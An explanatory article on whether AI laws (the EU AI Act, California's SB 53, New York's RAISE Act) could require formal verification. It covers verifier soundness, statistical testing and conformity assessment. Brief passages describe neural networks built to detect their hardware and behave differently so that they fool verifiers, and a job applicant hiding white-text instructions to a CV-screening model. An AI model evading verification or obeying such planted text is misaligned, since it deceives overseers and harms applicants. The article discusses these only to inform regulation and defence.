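# Formal verification requirements in AI regulation

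## What formal verification is, and how regulators usually check products

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer, that a system meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers. Chip designers do it routinely, and engineers have used it on compilers, device drivers and avionics. The wider family of mathematical techniques for specifying, modelling and verifying systems is called formal methods.

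Laws on artificial intelligence mostly require companies to keep documents, manage risks, run tests and, for some products, pass an assessment before sale. Whether a law could sensibly also require formal proof depends on what a proof establishes about a system and how it would fit with the evidence regulators already accept.

### Model, specification, proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. An engineer gives a verifier (the program that looks for a proof) a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier normally provides a counterexample, a case in which the property fails. Some tools also produce a written proof when the property holds.

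The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, whose surroundings might be the operating system. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. The proof shows that the model meets the specification, and the resulting claim has the form "for every input in set X, property P holds."

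Bollig (2025), in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. It uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training rather than from rules somebody wrote. The network has three inner neurons and is meant to return the larger of two numbers. For 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026. That looks about right, so Bollig states the property that, for every pair of numbers that are zero or more, the output is at least as large as each of them. The verifier then searches for a pair of such numbers that violates this property and finds 4 and 93, for which the network returns 92.79.

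The weights show why. Whenever the second number is larger, the output is 0.9972 times the second number, minus 0.0048 times the first, plus 0.07. The added 0.07 makes up the shortfall only while the numbers are small. If X contains only pairs in which both numbers lie between 0 and 9, the property holds for all of the infinitely many pairs in X, and a few lines of algebra prove it. (The margin is smallest when both numbers are 9, where the output exceeds 9 by only 0.0016.) The network and the property are the same as before, so calling a network "formally verified" means little without specifying the set of inputs.

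The property needs the same scrutiny. Bollig's condition requires an output no smaller than the inputs but does not require it to equal the larger one, so a program that returned 1,000 for every pair between 0 and 9 would satisfy it. This condition is easy to correct, but writing a correct one is harder for most of what people want from AI. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification should be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they concede that writing one may be impossible for some tasks. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. That requirement is simple to write, but the environment is then hard to model. In rush-hour traffic, they say, nobody may be able even to list all the variables that matter.

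### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Testing means running the system on some inputs and observing the results. Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The company can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of failure-free tests gives approximately the same bound, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure.

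This result is enough for many products, but it holds only for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. A tester who drew 3,000 pairs of numbers between 0 and 9 would find no fault in Bollig's network and would correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% for such pairs. A customer who used larger numbers would still get wrong answers.

The bound also does not hold against an attacker, who has no reason to choose inputs at random. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even blind guessing would find a failure after about a thousand tries on average, and attackers have better methods. Bollig cites work on medical AI in which a slight, deliberate change to an image can turn a diagnosis of a skin lesion from benign to malignant. The property that would rule this out is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input.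 Testing a sample of those inputs can refute this property by finding one counterexample, but it cannot establish it.

Failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between verifiers. One set of problems contains counterexamples hidden so that the standard search for attacks has trouble finding them.

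A proof of local robustness has no failure rate and needs no assumption about where inputs come from. However, it applies to a model of the product, not the product itself. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the guarantees as "only as good as the model". Testing the finished product covers the actual chip, camera and wiring, including faults that no modeller thought of, so engineers who prove things about their software still test it.

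### When to believe a proof

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds in its model of the system. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A tool can have one quality without the other. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes PyRAT, a tool its developers describe as sound, and as complete for networks built from one common type of neuron. SuperSimple, a simpler entrant in the 2026 contest, calculates outer limits on what a network can output. It reports a proof if those limits are enough to prove the property, and otherwise returns "unknown".

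Verifiers can need a lot of time to reach an answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust. The contest's strongest verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

Soundness matters more to a regulator, because a false "proved" would certify a system that lacks the required property, while an "unknown" is only a nuisance. The contest's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The count combines false proofs with missing counterexamples, so it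 can't be used to work out the rate of false proofs, but it does show that verifiers can have bugs like any other software.

The usual remedy is a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof. Because the checker accepts only steps that follow logically, the proof can be trusted even if the tool that found it is huge, badly written or itself an AI. The contest's organisers aim to require such proofs from entrants in the longer term. At present, relying on a "proved" result from most neural network verifiers means trusting the tool.

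Even after a proof has been checked, its conclusion depends on trusted assumptions, meaning everything the proof relies on but does not establish. *Pre-QED* (2026) lists some of these assumptions for OSS-Verify, a project that proves properties of open-source software libraries. The mathematical description of the processor and of the Linux operating system must match the real ones. The proof checker, Rocq, must be sound, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware it relies on. The proof also covers only the calls to a library that one particular test program makes.

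The specification is also an assumption, because no checker can verify that a theorem is the one people needed. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, a proof of a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing".

With neural networks, the model and the product can differ in their arithmetic. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but real chips round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were made to deceive, and an honest developer's network would probably not behave like that, but a regulator has to allow for dishonest developers.

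### The evidence a regulator can ask for

The main kinds of evidence form a rough order, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The company has described the product, its purpose and its known risks | The description |
| Process audit | The company followed a stated way of working | The product, despite a careful process |
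| Testing | The product behaved correctly on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on any other input |
| Statistical bound | Failures are rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | The rate under new conditions or under attack |
| Formal proof | No input in the stated set breaks the property | The specification, the model or another trusted assumption |

This order ranks claims by strength, not usefulness. A proof that one subroutine never divides by zero supports a stronger claim than a month of road tests, but a regulator learns far less from it about whether a car is safe. Although documentation ranks lowest, it is needed to interpret the other evidence, because without a record of what the product is for, nobody can judge whether the tests or the proof were relevant.

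Regulators seldom pick from this list directly. They work through legal procedures, which largely determine what evidence a company produces. The central procedure in European product law is conformity assessment, in which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. The manufacturer does this alone for many products, but for riskier ones, such as pacemakers, it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the task. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, applies the same procedure to the systems it classes as high-risk.

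Legal requirements tend to be broad ("an appropriate level of accuracy"), so companies look to harmonised standards to learn what will count as compliance. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. A company may take another route, but then has to make its own case. Much of what the law demands in practice is therefore set out in the standards, but Bollig observes that even standards rarely contain formal definitions. Without a precise definition of robustness, for example, a verifier has nothing to prove. Somebody would have to write the definition first, and choosing it would be a policy decision as much as a technical one.

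Aviation regulators use a related approach called a means of compliance, which is a method they accept for showing that a requirement is met. The rule sets the aim, the regulator publishes one or more accepted methods, and an applicant may propose a different one. This allows a regulator to accept formal proof even if the law doesn't mention it.

A safety case relies more on the company's reasoning. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. A claim might be that a model cannot carry out some harmful task. The evidence can include any combination of test results, expert judgement, data from use in the field and formal proof. Formal proof fits well in a safety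 case because the argument has to explain why the proved property matters for safety, which a certificate alone does not do.

Safety cases come from fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers design to a specification and the design then stays fixed. Lee and colleagues doubt that the same practice can be applied unchanged to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Developers discover what such a model can do after training it. Many applications also run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Such an update undermines both proofs and test reports, since they concern the earlier version.

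### Two meanings of "verification"

In AI policy, "verification" usually means that a third party checks something. Lee and colleagues propose a scheme that includes a "validator", a tool that government bodies or accredited outside firms would use to compare a company's safety case with published standards and verify that its evidence is authentic. That process doesn't involve proving a theorem, whereas in OSS-Verify, verification means that a program has checked a proof step by step.

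Engineers also use "verification" broadly, which adds to the confusion. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from a scientific body that advises the US government, defines verification as validating that a system meets its requirements and behaves as intended, which tests could do. A few paragraphs later, the same chapter uses the word to mean proof when it discusses neural networks. Seshia and colleagues apply even the term "formal verification" to simulations that search for violations of a formal specification but cannot rule them out.

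The difference affects what the law requires of a company. A statute that requires "independent verification" of a company's safety claims obliges it to let an outsider inspect its records, and perhaps its models. The company can comply fully without proving anything. A statute that required proof would have to specify the property to be proved, the set of inputs it must hold for, and the assumptions the regulator would accept.

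## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not require providers of high-risk systems to formally prove any property of those systems. It requires them to manage risks, test the system against thresholds, document the results and run a quality management system. For some systems, an outside body must also check this work before sale. Providers can include a formal proof in the documentation as evidence.

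### Which systems, and from when

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A system can count as high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III to the Act, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or biometric identification. It can also count as high-risk because it has a safety role in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU product law already requires a third party to assess.

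The main duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to its recitals, this was because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities.

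A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could postpone meeting the requirements described below until it significantly redesigns the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

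### Thresholds that the provider chooses

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system for the whole life of the product. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act gives no scale for what counts as acceptable. The measures, in order of preference, are to design risks out as far as is technically feasible, control those that cannot be eliminated, and inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system.

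The rule on testing is more precise. Paragraph 8 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. "Prior defined" means that a company must set its pass marks before it runs the tests, so it can't lower them after seeing the results. A probabilistic threshold is a pass mark expressed as a rate. For example, a system that reads medical images might have to miss no more than 2% of tumours, with 95% confidence.

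This wording sets statistical bounds, which allow for a lawful system to fail sometimes. A proof that no input in some set breaks a property would easily meet a threshold for that set, but it would not replace the tests, because paragraph 8 requires testing before sale.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a property that a verifier could prove. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A proof of local robustness would rule these out near a given input, but the article does not specify a distance or a set of inputs over which the output should stay the same.

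Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code* that "appropriate" does not specify a numerical threshold, so anyone who wants a pass-or-fail result has to choose one. They built 43 automatic checks for the Act's requirements, which run whenever a company deploys a new version of its software. The robustness threshold is based on the provider's own documented baseline and a minimum drawn from the state of the art. The program records the threshold with the result so that an auditor can dispute it. In two company deployments, the checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour.

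That is an improvement on a number hidden in a script. "Machine-checkable" here means only that a program evaluates each rule, such as whether a measured pass rate exceeds the threshold. The checks prove nothing about the model, and the provider still makes most of the choices.

### The file, and three words in the Act

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the data, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness. The provider must also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The "design specifications" in Annex IV are a description of the system, not a formal specification.

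Article 17 lists 13 elements of a company's quality management system, including data management, incident reporting, and test procedures for before, during and after development. The list also includes the techniques the company uses for "design verification", which could be formal methods or a manual review of the plans by engineers.

The Act's vocabulary can mislead a reader who arrives from computer science.

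| Word | Where it appears | What it means there |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Article 83, "Formal non-compliance" | Administrative faults, such as a missing declaration or registration |
| Proof | Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trial schemes) | A written statement that a company completed its activities in the scheme |
| Verification | Article 3, "biometric verification" | Checking that a person is who they claim to be |
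| Verification | Article 17, "design verification" | Checking a design, by whatever technique the provider chooses |

The verb "verify" also does not refer to mathematical proof in Annex VI or the 2026 amendment. Under Annex VI, the provider "verifies" its own quality management system, and the amendment requires certain assessments before sale to "verify" that a system complies.

### Who checks, and when they may open the model

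Article 43 sets out who assesses a high-risk system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, which vets assessors in Germany, give the fullest account of its procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself under Annex VI, without a notified body. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its technical file, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file.

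A provider of biometric systems may assess its own system's conformity if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. The notified body audits the quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and can access the training and test data where relevant. It may require more evidence or further tests if it isn't satisfied, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate.

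A notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only if access is necessary, all other reasonable ways of checking the system have failed, and the body gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

This order of steps suits testing much better than proof. A tester can learn a lot by sending inputs to a system and reading the answers, but a neural network verifier requires the weights, as did the proof about Bollig's small network. A notified body that wanted to run a verifier itself would first have to show that its other methods were insufficient. It could more easily ask the provider for a proof as "further evidence", a term broad enough to include one, but it would then be relying on the provider's tool and on the provider's assurance that the network in the proof is the one on sale.

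A notified body has to specify the kinds of AI it is competent to assess, and the amendment adds a list of codes for this purpose. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the regulation kept by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists codes for expert systems, machine learning on images or text, generative AI and agentic AI, among other types. The codes classify the technology, not the methods for assessing it, so a provider with a proof to submit could not tell from a body's codes whether anyone there could evaluate the proof.

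AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the Act's requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues tabulated these procedures and found that they vary widely. Some involve examining a sample product without auditing the company's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI, because a one-time inspection cannot establish how an opaque or continually learning system will behave. They want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and to continue monitoring after approval.

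The law has since moved in their direction. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment would have added the audit of the company but dropped the examination of the file and the power to demand tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would merely reverse the gap. The version that legislators adopted requires both, and applies the follow-up audits from Annex VII as well. (AI in machinery now follows a separate route: the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.)

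The Act also leaves a gap for custom-made medical software. Such software can belong to the highest risk class because an error could kill a patient, but medical device law exempts it from third-party assessment unless the device is an implant. Since the AI Act's classification depends on that assessment, the high-risk duties do not apply to the exempt software. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this.

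Their employer's role gives the authors a reason to value outside assessment, but anyone can check the legal text for the gaps they identify. Their argument about opacity is also relevant to formal proof, which would answer part of their worry about inspecting a system once but would not cover a system that keeps learning after the proof is complete.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for office jobs. Annex III covers tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts systems that play only a minor part in a decision, but not if they profile people, and ranking applicants by their work history is profiling. The software is therefore high-risk. Because it isn't biometric, the company does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

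The company sets up its quality management system, analyses the risks, fixes its thresholds, and then trains and tests the tool. Its technical file would contain roughly the following:

- the tool's purpose and version, and the instructions for employers, including the accuracy they can expect
- an explanation of what the model optimises for (similarity to successful past employees, say) and why the company chose this
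- the origin of the training CVs, how staff labelled them, and which groups of applicants they under-represent
- the risks, such as low scores for people with career breaks, with the measures taken and the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable
- the metrics and thresholds, such as the largest permitted gap between the scores of equally experienced men and women
- signed and dated test reports, with accuracy figures for particular groups
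- the means by which a recruiter can question, ignore or reverse a ranking
- protection against attacks, such as an applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text
- the standards the company followed, or a description of what it did instead
- the plan for monitoring the tool after sale
- the EU declaration of conformity, in which the company takes responsibility for compliance.

A small or medium-sized company may present these elements in a simplified form, which the amendment instructs the Commission to draw up. After completing its Annex VI check, the company signs the declaration, applies the CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file for ten years. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can demand the file later, but nobody outside the company has to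 read it before employers start using the tool to reject applicants.

The company could include a proof in this file, for example that an applicant's name never affects the score. If ordinary code deletes the name everywhere it occurs before the model reads the CV, the proof is short and covers every possible CV, which makes it stronger than any number of tests with swapped names. The result is still modest, because the model can infer a woman's sex from a year of maternity leave or from captaining a women's football team.

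After sale, the company must repeat the assessment only if it makes a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical credit-advice chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the assessment, the team updates the collection, and the rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights have not changed, so no new assessment follows. A CV tool that consulted a changing library of job descriptions could drift in the same way.

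The example is hypothetical and slightly unfair to the Act, since the duties to manage risks and monitor the product continue after sale. But the company would still have to notice the problem itself. A proof would help only if the new documents were still among the inputs it covered, and somebody would have to check that too.

### Sixty-six checks, thirteen of them tests

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) set out to determine what an assessor would do with such a file. They sorted the Act's duties into 11 requirements and divided these into 48 smaller ones, each with one or more checks based on standards, audit manuals and research papers. Each check is either a control, which concerns processes and records, or a test, which concerns how the system behaves.

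Of the 66 checks in Buscemi and colleagues' tables, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. The controls include confirming that the company has a written quality policy, assigned responsibilities and a procedure for deleting old data. Even some of the tests check the company's testing rather than the system itself. For stress testing, the assessor determines whether the company has exposed the system to extreme loads, and for red teaming (simulated attacks), whether adversarial testing takes place. The proportions depend partly on how finely Buscemi and colleagues divided each duty, and they present the mapping as a starting point that others can revise. Still, the mapping gives a fair idea of what an assessment would involve.

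The case study applies the mapping to an intrusion detector that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to recognise cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The detector combines machine learning with explicit logical rules. A verifier might be able to prove useful properties of the rules, such as that a certain kind of forged message always raises an alarm. The case study instead uses the usual kinds of evidence: simulated heavy traffic, synthetic attacks, logs of each decision, and engineers' reviews of doubtful alerts.

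The table for robustness, where one would expect formal proof to appear, lists seven checks: stress testing, drift detection, fault injection, backup components, red teaming, handover to a human, and calibration of the model's confidence scores. None involves a proof. Buscemi and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, only in the tables on risk management and technical documentation. One of those citations supports the step of deciding whether a system is high-risk, which is a legal question that a robustness proof cannot settle.

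### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks, and why it has no special status

ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 is a methodology for choosing and applying formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property that should hold there. The standard describes several such properties. Stability corresponds to local robustness. Sensitivity concerns how much the output can change as the input varies. Relevance concerns which parts of the input determine the output, so that an expert can judge whether they are the right ones. Reachability applies to networks that act repeatedly in an environment, such as controllers, and concerns whether they can reach a dangerous state.

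The user then picks a technique that can handle the network and the property. Options include a solver, which searches for a counterexample until it finds one or rules them all out, and abstract interpretation, which calculates outer limits on the network's possible outputs. The standard also covers the use of these methods from design through to operation, when inputs may move outside the region that the original proof covered.

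This is much more specific than "appropriate", but the user still has to choose the region. A company could follow the method and prove stability only for changes too small to matter. The standard makes that choice visible, so others can at least object to it.

Following ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Article 40 limits that presumption to harmonised standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may still list ISO/IEC 24029-2 in its technical documentation as one of the other specifications it has applied, and an assessor may find the results persuasive. Its legal status would change if the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission published the reference, or if a harmonised standard required its use.

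The harmonised standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues listed the standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286) as unfinished drafts. Jacobs and colleagues described the requested standards as still pending in an article published in July 2026. That month, the European Union gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

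The duties will now begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If they aren't, a notified body will have to assess biometric systems, unless the Commission adopts common specifications. The CV tool's provider will assess its own compliance either way, but without standards it will have to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate".

The standards could also reduce outside scrutiny. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body if it applies harmonised standards, and the amended Article 43 keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, provided that the standards cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. If the robustness standard required only documents, nobody outside the company might examine the model. If it required proof for certain small networks, manufacturers using this option would normally have to carry out formal verification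 for those networks, even though the Act doesn't mention it.

### Why the Act leaves the method open

The Act applies to very different technologies. A credit score may come from a short formula, a tumour detector from a neural network, and a recruitment tool from a language model. A duty to prove robustness would be easy to meet for the formula but often impractical for the language model. If the law prescribed today's verification methods, legislators would also have to amend it as the methods changed. Setting a general duty in the law and leaving the details to standards avoids this.

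Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* traces the Act's controls to precaution and proportionality. On that view, a provider should take reasonable steps to reduce a risk before sale, and the law should not demand more than the risk warrants. Requiring a proof that nobody can yet produce would amount to a ban. Even the winner of the 2026 verification contest did not resolve some questions about image classifiers trained to be robust, and most commercial systems have had no such training.

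Feasibility may improve, but fundamental rights pose a harder problem because people disagree about which property to verify. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirements. A tool that selects those 80 people makes no mistakes, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To fill the jobs at equal rates, it would have to select 40 from each group, rejecting ten qualified men and accepting ten unqualified women. A program could check whether a tool selects only qualified people or whether it selects equal shares of each group, since both conditions are precise. But they can't both hold in this case, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one. A critic could add that the requirements themselves came from years of biased hiring.

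Paul and Nandy faced the same difficulty when they tried to automate a check for the "possible biases" that Article 10 requires providers to look for. Their program changes an applicant's demographic details and compares the system's answers on eight measurable features. They had to choose these features, and an answer can be unfair in a way that none of them captures.

These are good reasons not to require a proof that a CV tool is fair, but they are a weaker defence of the whole arrangement. Critics complain that the Act certifies paperwork, and they are right to a considerable degree, because under the Annex VI assessment route the same company writes the file, sets the thresholds and approves the result. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that, in many cases, passing an assessment will not justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. They add that the CE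 marking does not protect a company from liability for a defective product.

A signed, dated test report commits a company to a claim, and the Act provides for fines if the company gives authorities incorrect or misleading information. An investigator who suspects discrimination can compare the disparity between groups that the company accepted in the report with the disparity in actual hiring decisions. However, this comparison happens after the harm has occurred, and only if somebody investigates.

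The feasibility argument is weakest for the ordinary software around an AI model. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene or stop them. These requirements mostly concern conventional code, for which formal methods have a long record. Buscemi and colleagues describe one check as confirming that a human operator can take control "at any time during operation". Trying the stop button a few dozen times can't establish that, but a proof could, at least for a formal model of the software. Their table classifies this check as a control, so it doesn't require a test.

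## Laws on frontier models in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, but other laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, however the models are later used. None of the laws that the EU, California, New York and China have adopted requires developers to prove anything mathematically about a model. Only China sets a numerical pass mark, and it applies to answers to test questions, not to the probability of a disaster.

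### Europe: the provider decides what is acceptable

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025.

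"State of the art" here describes the evaluation, not its result, so a provider that ran the best available tests and found its model dangerous would have met the duty to evaluate. The separate duty to mitigate risks has no stated level at which the provider may stop mitigating.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies some of this detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, while one that doesn't has to show that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

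Under that chapter, a company first writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do. A tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. For each new model, the company examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and it must explain this judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

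The risk estimate can be a number or a verbal rating, so the Code permits a numerical bound on risk but does not require one. It also permits proof without requiring it. Its examples of evaluation methods are empirical, such as question sets, red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people with a task.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider searches and finds nobody qualified. The AI Office can demand more information and evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall a model. The provider therefore judges first what is "acceptable", but an official with access to the model can overrule that judgement.

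### From "reasonable assurance" to a published plan

California came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2024. Early versions of Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The drafters specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, so the standard was well short of proof. In August 2024 legislators weakened it to "reasonable care". This changed the test from how confident one could be in the outcome to whether a court would find that the developer had behaved as a careful company would have.

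Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it would set strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. An expert group he convened then recommended a policy based on transparency, which became Senate Bill 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 went further by letting the Attorney General revise the law's definitions by rule.

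California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

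New York's RAISE Act is now nearly a copy of California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. They replaced the whole text and dropped the prohibition, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

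The replacement, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), uses the same size thresholds as California. In its framework, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It must also send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

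SB 53 sets no numerical limit on risk. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The codified text on Counsel Stack has the same thresholds. These thresholds measure how severe the event would be. A numerical limit on risk would also need a probability, such as one in 100,000 per year, and the word "material" does not supply one. One developer could estimate the chance of such an event at one in 100 and another at one in a million, and each could call its own figure tolerable.

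Poor evidence is also hard to punish. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A framework with lax thresholds is not a violation if it covers the ten matters and the developer follows it. The Act's operative rules use the word "reasonable" chiefly to protect a developer that made a misleading statement in good faith, if the statement "was reasonable under the circumstances".

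This gives companies a reason to promise little, but it also makes their voluntary promises binding. If a company wrote in its framework that it would formally verify the software controlling access to its model weights, and then didn't, the Attorney General could sue.

### Who checks a framework

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a 2025 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In a September 2026 episode that fits this description, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider can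 notice that an assessment is missing, but judging whether a published one is any good requires access that the Midas Project doesn't have.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of how to implement SB 53 and is more favourable to the law. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The report argues that this arrangement helps with an "evidence dilemma" policymakers face, in which rules written too early may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. A law that produces evidence now, it argues, can support better rules later.

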